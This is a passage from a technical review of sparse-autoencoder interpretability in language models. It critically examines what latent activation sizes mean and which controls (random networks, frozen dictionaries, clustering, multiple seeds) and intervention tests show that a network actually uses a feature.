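With TopK, a latent's value also has to be among the k largest. A value of 0.3 can be kept on one input and set to zero on another where k other latents are larger. When an input has few features, TopK still keeps k latents, including some that aren't needed. The toy network in the refitting test represented 22 of its 32 features well, and each was active on 5% of inputs, so about 1.1 were present at a time. The TopK SAE had four non-zero latents on every input, so on average nearly three of them must have been sharing a feature with another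 latent or fitting leftover error.

Gao and colleagues showed where the order of the values stops being informative by changing k after training and reconstructing h from more or fewer of the largest latents. Adding latents in order of size improved the reconstruction up to the k used in training and slightly beyond it, but adding more made it substantially worse. The encoder outputs just below the cut-off are therefore not simply smaller amounts of other features. Training with two values of k at once largely fixed this, but made reconstruction at the original k slightly worse.

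A value can also be too small because another latent carries part of the feature. *Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs* reports partial absorption when the strengths of two features that occur together vary relative to each other. The latent for the main feature then sometimes fires weakly and sometimes not at all. In the earlier example, suppose "dog" has the value 1 and "golden retriever" 0.7. The absorbing SAE gives its "dog" latent the value 1 − 0.7 = 0.3, and its "golden retriever" latent supplies the rest. A dog of another breed with a "dog" value of only 0.3 would give the "dog" latent the same value. The reconstruction is exact in both cases, so the refitting test would show no error.

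More accurate sizes don't necessarily make latents easier to interpret. Rajamanoharan and colleagues asked raters whether individual latents were interpretable, scoring "no" as 0, "maybe" as 1 and "yes" as 2. Gated SAEs scored 0.13 higher than ordinary ones, with a 90% confidence interval from 0 to 0.26, and a separate significance test did not rule out chance. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic reported in a Transformer Circuits update that replacing the L1 penalty with one that levels off for large values improved reconstruction at a given sparsity but made the latents significantly less interpretable.

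### A posterior mean and its variance

The size of a posterior mean is hard to interpret without the posterior variance. Suppose two inputs have posterior means of 0.5 and 0.8. If the posterior standard deviation is 0.1, the means are three standard deviations apart, and the decoder can reliably use this latent to distinguish the inputs. If the standard deviation is 0.9, the means are only a third of a standard deviation apart, and the noise mostly obscures the difference.

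Baker and Li give a limit on how much information a latent can carry through Gaussian noise of variance σ²:

½ ln(1 + Var(μ)/σ²)

Here Var(μ) is the variance of the posterior mean across inputs, and the result is in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). A latent with Var(μ) = 0.25 can carry up to 1.63 nats if σ² = 0.01, but only 0.14 nats if σ² = 0.75, even though its means have the same spread in both cases.

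For the linear VAE, substituting the two variances above into the limit gives ½ ln(v/s²). With s² = 0.01, the limit is 2.30 nats for a component with variance 1 and 0.35 nats for a component with variance 0.02. The posterior mean of the first latent has a standard deviation only 40% larger than that of the second (0.99 against 0.71), but the first latent can carry more than six times as much information. The ratio Var(μ)/σ² also doesn't depend on the latent's units, because stretching a latent multiplies both variances by the same factor.

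The limit doesn't imply that the information concerns a single feature. As in the triangle example, the posterior variance can be far smaller than the real uncertainty about a feature's value. An ordinary SAE adds no noise, so it provides no such number.

### Intensity, certainty or neither

In a toy model, a larger feature value means more of the feature, because the experimenter defined it as an amount. Features in a language model have no such definition. For a property like anger, a larger latent value could plausibly mean more intense anger, or it could mean that the network has more evidence that the text is angry at all. The second reading seems more natural for a property like being in Arabic script, which a character either has or doesn't.

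A latent's activations usually fit its label better when they are large. This doesn't show that size measures certainty, because the same pattern appears when size measures only intensity. Suppose a feature is present on 1% of inputs, with values spread evenly between 0 and 1, and interference adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.2, about the typical reading error in SynthSAEBench.

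| Reading | Probability that the feature is present |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.4% |
| 0.6 | 31% |
| 0.9 | 99% |

The person reading the latent becomes more certain that the feature is present as the value grows, although the network in this example represents only an amount. Small readings are unreliable because the feature is rare and interference is common. In one of their tests, Gao and colleagues quantify this kind of certainty by fitting a formula that converts a latent's encoder output into the probability that a text has a known property, such as positive sentiment. With labelled texts, one can do the same for any latent, but the result describes what an observer should believe, not what the network computes.

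Several studies have found that small activations are harder to explain. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024), a language model wrote explanations of latents from examples of text that activated them. Explanations based on the strongest examples were more specific but missed more of the other activating texts. Explanations caught a smaller share of the examples with weaker activations, and the drop was steeper for explanations based on the strongest examples. Gao and colleagues compared simple token patterns with the activations of ReLU and TopK SAEs. The patterns accounted for over 1.5 times as large a share of the activations in TopK SAEs, with only slightly more false alarms. They attribute this to TopK removing spurious small activations. Even so, they report that many randomly chosen activations, especially in GPT-4, did not fit a single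 meaning.

These results have several possible explanations. A weak activation could be a mild case of the property, an uncertain case, or interference from something else. A label based on extreme examples could also be too narrow, such as "fury" for a latent that responds to any annoyance.

*From What to How* (2025) studied SAEs trained on CLIP, a model that relates images to text, and found that latents with larger values on their five strongest images tended to be more interpretable. This helps a researcher choose which latents to look at first. But because the finding compares different latents, it doesn't show whether an image that produces 0.8 on a given latent has more of the property than one that produces 0.4.

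Two recent papers reduce latents to on or off, for different reasons. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025), which uses SAE latents for statistical tests on collections of text, ignores size by default because it is not well understood. It still finds size useful for choosing the examples from which to write explanations. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) discards size before matching latents with labelled concepts, because one latent can represent different concepts at different sizes and a matching method that used size might reward this. If a latent means one thing at 0.3 and another at 0.9, a larger value indicates neither more of the property nor more certainty. Penalising such latents is sensible for a measure of interpretability, but discarding size also means the measure can't test whether the size of a latent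 that represents only one concept is accurate.

*SAEExplainer* (2026) comes closer to testing size directly. A language model reads an explanation of a latent and writes one set of texts that should activate it strongly and another that should activate it weakly. The score is the difference between the average peak activations of the two sets. Two levels are too few to show whether the latent's value rises steadily with the property in the explanation, since a latent that is only on or off could score well. The score is also in units of the latent's value, so doubling the latent's scale doubles the score.

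A better test would vary intensity and certainty separately. One set of texts could be clearly but mildly annoyed, and another could be ambiguous between fury and joking. A latent that measures certainty should be larger on the first set. The prediction for intensity is less clear, because a network might represent an average over the possibilities. A 50% chance of anger at strength 1 has the same expected strength as anger that is certain and has strength 0.5. The posterior mean of a linear VAE is such an expected value if the model's assumptions hold, so it would be 0.5 in both cases. The posterior variance could in principle separate them, but in a linear VAE it is the same for every input. The test would therefore need texts at several levels of both intensity and ambiguity, and people would have to rate the two independently before anyone looked at the latent values.

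## Do the latents describe the network or only its data?

A latent for Arabic script could exist because a language model learned something about Arabic, or because Arabic characters differ so much from the rest of the text that almost any network would give them distinctive activation vectors. An autoencoder can't distinguish these cases because it receives only h, which mixes the effects of the text and the language model's training.

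Researchers try to separate the two with controls that change one ingredient and keep the others.

| Control | What changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Random network | The network's weights | Text, autoencoder |
| Noise embeddings | The link between a word and its input vector | Trained weights, autoencoder |
| Random dictionary | Part of the autoencoder, which no longer learns | Text, network |
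| Clustering | The method of reconstruction, which can't combine latents | Text, network |
| New seed | The autoencoder's starting weights | Text, network, training procedure |

If a control changes one factor and the score hardly changes, a high score is not evidence about that factor. The latents may still differ between the original and the control in ways the score does not detect.

### Networks that have learned nothing

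In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained TopK SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared each trained model with three random versions. One was the model before its first training step. In the other two, they replaced each trained weight matrix with random numbers of the same mean and variance, except that one of the two kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the input. As a further control, they kept all the trained weights but gave every token a new random vector each time it occurred.

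They automatically scored the interpretability of 100 latents from each SAE. The score measured how well a language model, given an explanation of a latent, could judge whether the right tokens were marked in new examples. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the version with noise embeddings scored close to chance. In the smallest model, the random versions scored lower than the trained one. That gap fits an earlier result by Bricken and colleagues, whose scores separated a trained one-layer model from a random one.

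Latents from a random network can be easy to explain because the input text is already sparse. Let x have one entry per token in the vocabulary, with 1 for the current token and 0 for all others. The embedding is then h = Wx. In Pythia-70M, W stores about 50,000 token directions in 512 dimensions, with one feature active at a time. This is the easiest form of superposition, and it exists before any training. Heap and colleagues point out that multiplying by a weight matrix preserves this structure. A random matrix M turns h into Mh = (MW)x, which has new directions but the same sparse x.

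A random network may also create apparent sparsity. Heap and colleagues generated toy data like Conjecture's, and Gaussian data with the same mean and standard deviation. At the same explained variance, SAEs found much sparser codes for the toy data than for the Gaussian data, but the difference was small after both datasets had passed through an untrained two-layer network. An accurate and sparse reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that the inputs contained sparse features. Heap and colleagues leave open which of the two causes matters more in random language models.

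The latents of trained and random networks did differ in how many different tokens activated them. Heap and colleagues measured this by the entropy of each latent's activation across tokens, which is 0 for a latent that responds to a single token and about 2.1 for one that responds equally to eight. In trained models, the entropy rose from layer to layer. In random models, it was generally lower and didn't rise in this way. For example, one latent from a random model responded to "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving" and "Tony Stark". Only the trained model had latents that responded to many different tokens and still had accurate explanations.

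Heap and colleagues therefore claim only that average interpretability scores fail to show that SAEs learn anything from training, not that they learn nothing. A latent found in a random network can arise without training, but it may still be relevant in a trained one. A language model needs information about the current token, so a single-token latent may well track something the model uses.

The result may also depend on the data. Heap and colleagues cite work on chess-playing models in which SAEs extracted far more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones. They suggest that useful chess concepts, unlike words, need not be sparse in the input.

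### Dictionaries that have learned little

Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained language model and restricted the SAE instead. On one layer of Gemma-2-2B, they trained SAEs with 73,728 latents, about 160 of them active per input, and three restricted versions:

- The frozen decoder keeps its random starting directions, while the encoder learns.
- The soft-frozen decoder may move each direction, but only as long as its cosine with the starting direction stays at or above 0.8.
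- The frozen encoder keeps its random reading directions, while the thresholds and the decoder learn.

The table gives results for BatchTopK SAEs. Sparse probing here uses only the most relevant latent, and chance is 0.5. The editing score measures whether changing latent values alters one fact about a subject and leaves others intact.

| | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
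| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

On an automatic interpretability test, the soft-frozen SAE scored 0.88 and the fully trained one 0.90. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the restricted versions match trained SAEs and that current tests are not enough to establish that an SAE's features are meaningful.

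"Match" is too strong, because across three model layers and several types of SAE, the trained versions had significantly higher explained variance in all 30 comparisons, better probing accuracy in 21 and better editing scores in 20. Each version had only three runs, so the remaining comparisons are weak evidence that the versions perform equally well. The more useful finding is that much of a score doesn't depend on learned directions. In the table, the SAE with a frozen decoder keeps 87% of the trained SAE's lead over chance in probing, and the one with a frozen encoder keeps 62%. With tens of thousands of latents to choose from, some will track a given concept by luck.

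The soft-frozen decoder can also learn a lot about the features, so it is less random than it sounds. A decoder direction made of 0.8 parts of its random start and 0.6 parts of a true feature satisfies the constraint. Its cosine with the feature is 0.6, whereas two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues infer that this SAE must work by combining nearly fixed random directions, because they calculate a chance below 10⁻³¹⁵ that any starting direction is close enough to a given feature for the decoder to match it exactly. That calculation doesn't rule out partial matches like the one above.

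Freezing the decoder is also a weaker test than it seems, because interpretability scores and sparse probing depend on when a latent activates, which the encoder determines. Freezing the encoder is a harder test for these scores, and only about 30% of the latents then scored above 0.7 for interpretability. Even these latents reflect the data, since a high threshold on a random direction selects inputs with similar activation vectors.

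### Reconstruction by clustering

K-means clustering is a simpler baseline that doesn't combine features. It divides the activation vectors into groups and reconstructs each vector as the average of its group, which amounts to a code with one active latent of fixed size. If activation vectors are sums of many features, k-means should reconstruct them badly. To represent 100 nouns in each of ten kinds of context, it would need 1,000 clusters, while a code that adds features would need only 110 latents, one for each noun and each kind of context.

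On two layers of Pythia-70M, k-means with about 4,000 or 16,000 clusters explained 72–87% of the variance. Ordinary SAEs with the same number of latents do about as well, though better SAEs often exceed 90%. The first published figures for k-means were higher, at up to 90%, and suggested that only SAEs with more than 100 active latents could match it. Those figures used a different definition of explained variance, and correcting it made the result much less surprising. On GPT-2, a separate k-means run with 3,072 clusters explained about 87%, compared with 95% for an SAE with 32 active latents.

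High explained variance is therefore poor evidence that activation vectors are sums of sparse features. The clustering result does show that real activation vectors either form groups or vary mostly along a few directions. If the data were Gaussian and varied equally in all 512 dimensions, 16,000 clusters could explain only about 4% of the variance.

It is hard to judge whether SAEs beat clustering by enough, because an SAE code contains far more information than a cluster label. Naming one of 16,384 clusters takes 14 bits. Naming 100 active latents out of 16,384 takes about 875 bits, before counting their values. A fair comparison would give both methods the same number of bits. It would also test whether latents learned from some combinations of features can reconstruct new combinations, which clusters can't do.

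### Two seeds, two dictionaries

The controls so far test scores for whole dictionaries. Training the same SAE again from different random weights tests individual latents.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of TopK SAEs on the same activation vectors in the same order. They matched the latents of the two SAEs one to one, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction, choosing the matching with the highest average cosine similarity each time. A latent counted as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each. In Pythia-160M, with about 33,000 latents per SAE, 42% were shared, compared with 30% in Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 latents per SAE.

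The share of latents without a counterpart fell only slowly as more seeds were added. With nine SAEs on Pythia-160M, about 35% of the latents in a given SAE still had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Larger dictionaries and more active latents reduced the overlap, while longer training increased it.

Many of the unshared latents were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its explanation scored 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1. Its partner in the other SAE responded to fragments of words, and the cosine similarity between the two was only 0.10. Interpretability therefore does not guarantee that a second training run would produce the same latent.

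The threshold of 0.7 is far above chance but lenient. The composed features described earlier lie halfway between two true directions, so they have a cosine of 0.71 with each, as does a latent that has absorbed a parent feature. A correct latent in one SAE could therefore count as shared with a mixed one in another.

#### Unstable latents in a stable region

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 TopK SAEs, differing only in their starting weights, on one layer of GPT-2. For each latent in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 had a decoder direction with a cosine of at least 0.7. On average, a latent had a match in about 75% of them, a higher rate than in Paulo and Belrose's test, which used other models and also compared encoders. About 52% of latents reappeared in at least 95% of runs, and about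 10% in at most 5%.

The type of SAE mattered a great deal.

| | Active latents | Explained variance | Stable latents | Unstable latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 81% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 62% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52% | 9.8% |

Longer training didn't remove the unstable latents, whose share levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens. They activated less often than stable ones, and 39% of their explanations mentioned a substring, compared with 11% for stable latents. Removing them also harmed reconstruction and the model's predictions less than removing stable latents did, even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four unstable latents for every stable one.

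The unstable latents had some structure, since their directions stayed within a smaller part of the activation space that was much the same in every run. SAEs trained from different seeds seem to divide this region in different ways. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with synthetic data in which 80 features had unrelated directions in 32 dimensions and another 20 shared a single plane. The SAEs found the 80 in almost every run. Latents for the other 20 reappeared in only about a quarter of runs and matched the true directions poorly, although the SAEs found the region that contained them.

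Stability also distinguished trained networks from random ones, which interpretability scores had failed to do. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable latents fell sharply, although explanations of the latents could still score well. This is a little surprising, because if a random network passes on a clean set of token features, every run should find them. One possible reason is that a TopK SAE must activate 64 latents even where the token accounts for most of h, and the surplus latents have nothing definite to fit.

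#### What disagreement and agreement show

Differences between two runs' dictionaries can't come from the network or the text, which are the same in both. If a latent appears in one run and almost never again, its direction depends on the SAE's starting weights, so finding it once is weak evidence that it is a unit of the network. It could still be one, since a lucky run might have found a true direction that the others missed. In the synthetic test, for example, the 20 unstable features were real by construction.

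As with Conjecture's dictionaries of different sizes, agreement between runs doesn't establish that the latents are right, because all the runs share a training objective and can repeat the same systematic error. Agreement across many seeds does rule out directions that a single run found by accident. SAEs with an L1 penalty were the most stable type, yet the same penalty favoured composed features in the earlier toy example. Linear VAEs are the extreme case. If the principal components have different variances, every successful run finds the same components up to sign, whether or not they match any feature.

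### Dictionaries of different sizes

The researcher chooses the number of latents, and this choice changes what the latents mean. A small dictionary might have one latent for dogs, while a larger one might have separate latents for terriers, poodles and retrievers. Patrick Leask and colleagues argued in 2025 that SAE latents are therefore not canonical, meaning that they are not the only set of units into which the network's activity divides. They also found that a second SAE can break the first one's latents into parts.

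A larger dictionary can replace a smaller one's general latents with specific ones. If latents were the network's basic units, the larger dictionary should instead keep the ones already found and add those that were missing. Reconstruction error also doesn't indicate which size is right. This is a good argument against treating any one dictionary as an inventory of the network, but it is less decisive against the existence of basic units, because a network could represent both "dog" and each breed, with the dictionary's size determining which level the SAE has room for.

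The argument also depends on how one decides that two latents are the same. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) lists four things to compare: decoder directions, activation patterns, effects on the output and verbal explanations. These comparisons can give different results. In the earlier absorption example, comparing directions would miss the fault in the "dog" latent, which shows only in its activations. Pairing latents one to one also fails when one dictionary splits a feature among several latents. The paper therefore allows fractional matches, which record how much of a latent's activity corresponds to each counterpart in the other dictionary.

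### Controlling false discoveries

Someone who searches 30,000 latents for one that tracks sentiment will find many that correlate with it by chance. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, addresses this with knockoffs, artificial copies of the latents that have no connection to the label beyond what the real latents supply. The method took the following steps on one layer of Pythia-70M:

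1. From an SAE with 32,768 latents, Enkhbayar selected the 512 with the highest average activation on 4,096 sentences from film reviews, each labelled positive or negative.
2. For each latent, he generated a random knockoff, without using the labels. Together, the knockoffs imitate the correlations among the real latents.
3. He trained a classifier to predict the label from all 512 latents and all 512 knockoffs.
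4. For each latent j, he subtracted the size of the knockoff's coefficient from the size of the latent's own, Δⱼ = |bⱼ| − |b̃ⱼ|.

If a latent adds nothing to the prediction, it and its knockoff are interchangeable, so Δⱼ is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of latents below −t therefore estimates how many useless ones lie above t. The method picks the smallest threshold t for which

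(1 + number with Δⱼ ≤ −t) / (number with Δⱼ ≥ t) ≤ 0.1

so that, on average, no more than 10% of the selected latents should be false discoveries. The threshold was 0.158, and 129 latents passed it. That is 25% of the 512 candidates but only 0.4% of the dictionary.

The null hypothesis is narrower than the paper's title suggests. The hypothesis for each latent is that it adds no information about the sentiment label once the other latents are known. A latent can fail this test because another one carries the same information, or because it represents something unrelated to sentiment, such as a date. Enkhbayar describes the 75% that failed as noise or spurious correlations, but failing the test doesn't show that. A good latent for Arabic script would fail on English film reviews.

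Passing the test doesn't show that a latent describes the network either. The labels come from human readers, so the test measures how latents relate to people's judgements of the text. A latent that responds only to the word "terrible" would probably pass, and SAEs find single-word latents in random networks too. Repeating the test on a random network would show how many of the 129 discoveries depend on training.

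The guarantee is also only approximate here. It requires knockoffs with the same joint distribution as the latents, but Enkhbayar generates them from a Gaussian distribution. Unlike Gaussian values, SAE latents are never negative and are often exactly zero. One of the selected latents was active on 5% of the sentences. The reported accuracy of 77.4% is inconclusive because it comes from the training data, and the paper is inconsistent about whether that classifier used only the selected latents.

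### Counting features without naming them

If individual latents are unreliable, some properties of the whole code may still be informative. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, estimate how many features a layer represents from the way activation is distributed over the latents. Let pᵢ be latent i's share of the total activation over many inputs. The effective number of features is the exponential of the entropy of these shares:

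F = exp(−Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

Four equally active latents give F = 4. Two latents with shares of 90% and 10% give F = 1.4. The ratio F/m, where m is the layer's number of dimensions, measures superposition. A ratio above 1 means the layer represents more effective features than it has dimensions. In the triangle, a correct SAE with equally active latents gives F = 3 and a ratio of 1.5.

In toy models with known superposition, the SAE-based measure had a correlation of 0.94 with the true amount. This supports using the measure to rank networks by superposition, but it doesn't show that the measured values are accurate, since a measure that always returned twice the true amount would have a perfect correlation.

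An aggregate measure such as F can be correct even when the individual latents don't match the true features. In the composed-feature example, the four diagonal latents share the activation equally, as latents for the four true features would, so F is 4 in both cases. Other errors do change F. If an SAE splits each of the triangle's features between two latents that are active on different inputs, F doubles to 6. Bereska and colleagues report that F stabilizes as the dictionary grows if the sparsity penalty is suitable. In a real network, though, the true features aren't known, so they can't guide the choice of penalty.

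The measure also assumes that a feature's activation reflects how much of the layer's capacity it takes up. Bereska and colleagues justify this by the L1 penalty, which makes latents compete for a limited total activation. They interpret F as the smallest number of neurons that could represent the features without interference, but this interpretation fails when features have unequal shares of the activation. If one feature accounts for 90% of the activation and ten others for 1% each, F is only 1.7, even though eleven features need eleven dimensions to avoid interference under linear encoding. In a two-dimensional layer, the ratio would be 0.87, and the layer would appear to have no superposition.

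A ratio of features to dimensions above 1 also doesn't show that a network learned to compress. Even a randomly initialized network stores tens of thousands of tokens in a few hundred dimensions. Suppose an SAE gave each token its own latent, and every latent activated with the same strength whenever its token occurred. If the token frequencies had an entropy of 10 bits, the feature count F would be 2^10, or 1,024. An untrained Pythia-70M, which has 512 dimensions, would then appear to hold two features per dimension.

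Comparisons within one network are easier to defend because some of these errors stay roughly constant. Bereska and colleagues tracked the effective number of features during grokking, in which a network suddenly begins to generalise long after it has fitted its training data. The number dropped sharply at that transition. The text and the architecture didn't change, so they can't explain the drop, but a change in how well the SAE fits could still contribute. Repeating the measurement with several seeds and dictionary sizes at each stage could test this.

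## What shows that a network uses the feature a latent reads?

A latent can read a feature that the network never uses, even if the latent reappears with every seed and disappears when the network's weights are random. Training can leave information in h that no later layer uses.

The statement that a network "has a feature for sentiment" could mean any of four things, and each needs different evidence.

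| | Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation | The latent value rises and falls with the property | Labelled inputs, including some that separate the property from its usual companions |
| Decodability | h contains enough information to predict the property | A classifier trained on h that works on new inputs, and does worse on a random network |
| Effect | Changing the latent changes the output | An intervention, compared with equally large changes in other directions |
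| Unit | Later layers compute with the property as one quantity | Interventions on the latent's possible parts, showing that only their combined value matters |

The encoder computes a latent from h, so if a latent closely tracks a property, that property can be decoded from h. The reverse doesn't hold, because a classifier can find information in h that no single latent represents. Neither correlation nor decodability is enough to show that the feature affects the network's output.

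### Information without use

Suppose a network stores two features along orthogonal directions of length 1, so that h = x₁w₁ + x₂w₂, but its output depends only on the first:

y = w₁·h = x₁

An SAE has learned both directions and returns both values correctly. For x = (0.8, 0.5), the second latent is 0.5. Ablating this latent (setting it to zero) removes 0.5w₂ from h but leaves the output at 0.8. Ablating the first latent reduces the output to 0. The network doesn't use x₂, even though the second latent reads it perfectly.

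If the two features usually occur together with similar values, the second latent predicts the output almost as well as the first. A search for latents that predict the output would select both, and only an intervention would distinguish them.

Even if an ablation has no measured effect, the network might still use x₂ for an output that nobody measured, or only on inputs that nobody tried.

Because of superposition, ablating a latent can also change the output when the network doesn't use the latent's feature. If the two directions overlap by −½, as in the triangle, the output for the same input is 0.8 − 0.25 = 0.55. Ablating the second latent raises it to 0.8 by removing interference, although x₂ contributes nothing useful. A small effect is therefore weak evidence of use unless it clearly exceeds the effect of ablating other active latents.

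### An effect without a unit

In another network, two later neurons read the features separately, so one outputs x₁ and the other x₂. The directions are orthogonal again, but this time the SAE has a single latent for the sum:

z = (x₁ + x₂)/√2, with decoder direction (w₁ + w₂)/√2

The composed features that SAEs learned in an earlier example are latents of this kind. For x = (0.8, 0.4), the latent is about 0.85. Ablating it has a large effect, changing the outputs from 0.8 and 0.4 to 0.2 and −0.2, even though no part of the network computes the sum.

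The table compares this network with one that has a single neuron for x₁ + x₂.

| Input | Latent | Two separate neurons | One neuron for the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0.4) | 0.85 | 0.8 and 0.4 | 1.2 |
| (0.4, 0.8) | 0.85 | 0.4 and 0.8 | 1.2 |
| (0.8, 0.4), latent ablated | 0 | 0.2 and −0.2 | 0 |

Ablation has a large effect in both networks, so it can't distinguish them, but comparing the first two rows does. The latent value is the same in both rows, and only the separate neurons respond differently. One can therefore test whether a latent is a unit by changing h while keeping the latent value fixed and checking whether the later layers respond. In this example, adding 0.4(w₂ − w₁) to h turns the first input into the second.

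This test is hard to run on a language model. Many other features affect the output, so the change has to be limited to possible parts of the latent, and nobody has a list of those parts. A larger dictionary could supply candidates, such as separate latents for dog breeds to test a "dog" latent. If later layers respond differently to the candidates, they don't use the latent as a single feature. If they respond the same way, they might still distinguish parts that nobody tested. A network could also use the sum of the parts in one layer and the separate parts in another, so researchers have to specify which component they claim reads the latent.

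### Ablation, steering and the leftover error

Ablation and steering both move h along a decoder direction. To change latent i from zᵢ to a chosen value t, one computes

h′ = h + (t − zᵢ)dᵢ

Setting t = 0 ablates the latent, and setting t above zᵢ steers the network towards whatever the latent represents. The formula leaves the rest of h unchanged, including the reconstruction error h − ĥ.

Replacing h instead with a reconstruction made from the altered code would also delete the reconstruction error, which can change h more than ablating the latent does. Suppose an SAE explains 90% of the variance with 64 active latents that contribute equally along orthogonal directions. The error is then about 32% of the length of a typical activation vector (measured from the average), and each latent's contribution is about 12%.

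How much the error matters to the network is a separate question from its length. Baker and Li measure this with the fraction of loss recovered:

(L₀ − L_SAE)/(L₀ − L)

L is the language model's normal next-token loss, L_SAE is the loss when the reconstruction replaces h, and L₀ is the loss when zeros replace h. If these are 3, 3.35 and 10, for example, the SAE recovers 95% of the loss, even though a rise of 0.35 in the loss means that the probability of the correct token typically falls by about 30%. The percentage is high mainly because replacing h with zeros raises the loss so much.

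Keeping the error avoids this damage, but part of the feature can remain in the error or in other latents. In the earlier triangle example with true values (0.7, 0.5, 0.3), the SAE's first latent was 0.3, so ablating it would leave 0.4 of feature 1 in h. A "dog" latent affected by absorption is already zero on golden retrievers, so ablating it there does nothing. In both cases, the test understates how much the network relies on the feature.

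To ablate a feature in a VAE, the latent should be set to the value it takes when the feature is absent, rather than to zero. In the earlier example, the posterior mean was 2.83 with the feature and −0.31 without it, so setting the latent to zero would leave about a tenth of the feature in place.

### Activations outside their usual range

An intervention can create activation vectors that no text would produce. In the second toy network, ablation left one feature with a value of −0.2, although the features are never negative. Strong steering increases this risk. Suppose a later neuron computes ReLU(x₁ − 2), and x₁ never exceeds 1 on real inputs. Steering x₁ to 3 activates this neuron, which outputs zero on every real input. The output of the network may change a lot, but that doesn't show how the network normally uses x₁.

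Strong steering also weakens every other feature, because language models rescale activation vectors before later layers process them. If h has length 10 and steering adds an orthogonal vector of length 20, the result has length 22.4. Rescaling it to length 10 shrinks the contribution of the original h to 45% of its size. A change in the output could come from this weakening rather than the added feature.

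It's safer to use values that the latent takes on real inputs, to try several strengths, and to compare the results with changes of the same size along other directions. Even a realistic value can be unusual in context, for example if the "golden retriever" latent stays active after someone ablates the "dog" latent.

### What the weights show

Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, study latents through the network's weights instead of the texts that activate them. They compare each latent's encoder and decoder directions with three parts of the language model:

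- The input embeddings show which tokens the encoder direction responds to.
- The output vectors show which next tokens the decoder direction makes more likely.
- The attention weights of the next layer show how the decoder direction affects the flow of information between tokens.

An attention head compares the query at one position with the keys at that position and earlier ones, and takes most of its information from the positions that match best. A latent can therefore change which positions the head attends to, through the query, or how much attention the latent's own position receives, through the key.

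Liu and Deng classify a latent as semantic if its ten most strongly associated tokens have similar spellings and similar embeddings, and if its scores are concentrated on a few tokens. Averaged over layers, 24% of latents in Gemma-2-2B and 26% in Gemma-2-9B met these criteria when judged by output tokens. These percentages depend on the thresholds, which they set at the median values of one layer about two thirds of the way through each model.

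The trend across layers is more informative. In Llama-3.1-8B, the share of latents associated with output tokens rose from almost zero in the first layers to over 50% in the last. The share associated with input tokens started high and became negligible after the first third of the model. So an early latent can recognise a token without directly promoting any token. The two measures gave similar results in the Gemma models, which use the same vectors for input and output tokens.

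Liu and Deng ablated up to 100 semantic latents in each tested layer of Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. For each latent, they used the prompt that activated it most and measured the change in the score of its top token. For comparison, they ablated a non-semantic latent that was active at the same position. The semantic latent had the larger effect in 88–100% of pairs, depending on the test. The median effect was between 0.8 and 7.1 for semantic latents and between 0.02 and 0.13 for non-semantic latents.

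This is good evidence that the latents have the predicted effect, but the test was fairly easy. Liu and Deng chose each token because the decoder direction points towards it, so a direct effect on the token's score follows from the arithmetic. The experiment shows that later layers don't cancel that effect, at least on the prompts where the latent is strongest.

The attention experiment tests a less obvious prediction. For each head, Liu and Deng calculated how a position containing only one latent would divide its attention among positions that each contained one other latent. They picked out two kinds of latent:

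- A query specialist gives more than 95% of its attention to ten other latents in at least one head.
- A key hub receives, in at least one head, more than 25% of the attention of each of the ten latents that attend to it most, on average.

The calculation made useful predictions at real positions, even though these contain many latents at once. Ablating a query specialist changed attention in the predicted head far more than ablating a matched latent, with median ratios between 43 and 2,161 across the tests. For key hubs, the ratios were between 9 and 37. Some of the difference may come from the matching, because Liu and Deng matched latents by the length of their decoder directions but used prompts on which the specialist or hub was at its strongest. That is unlikely to account for ratios in the hundreds.

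An explanation based on the texts that activate a latent can miss an effect the latent has. In the Gemma models, non-semantic latents had higher attention scores than semantic ones in most layers. In the early layers of Llama, latents that recognised input tokens could have the higher scores.

None of this shows that the latents are units, because an attention head responds to any direction that overlaps with what it reads. In the second toy network, a head that reads only x₁ would respond to the latent for the sum 71% as strongly as to the true direction of x₁. Liu and Deng compared each latent with other latents, but showing that a latent is a unit would require comparing it with its possible parts.

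### Latents that predict errors

In *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence*, Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues (2026) tested whether changing a latent that predicts a model's wrong answers corrects those answers. They studied Gemma 3 models with 1 billion and 4 billion parameters, using SAEs with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents at two layers of each model. The questions came from eight multiple-choice datasets covering common sense, science, medicine and other subjects.

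The effect is easy to measure on multiple-choice questions. The model gives each answer letter a score, and the margin is the correct letter's score minus the highest score among the wrong letters, so it is positive when the correct letter scores highest.

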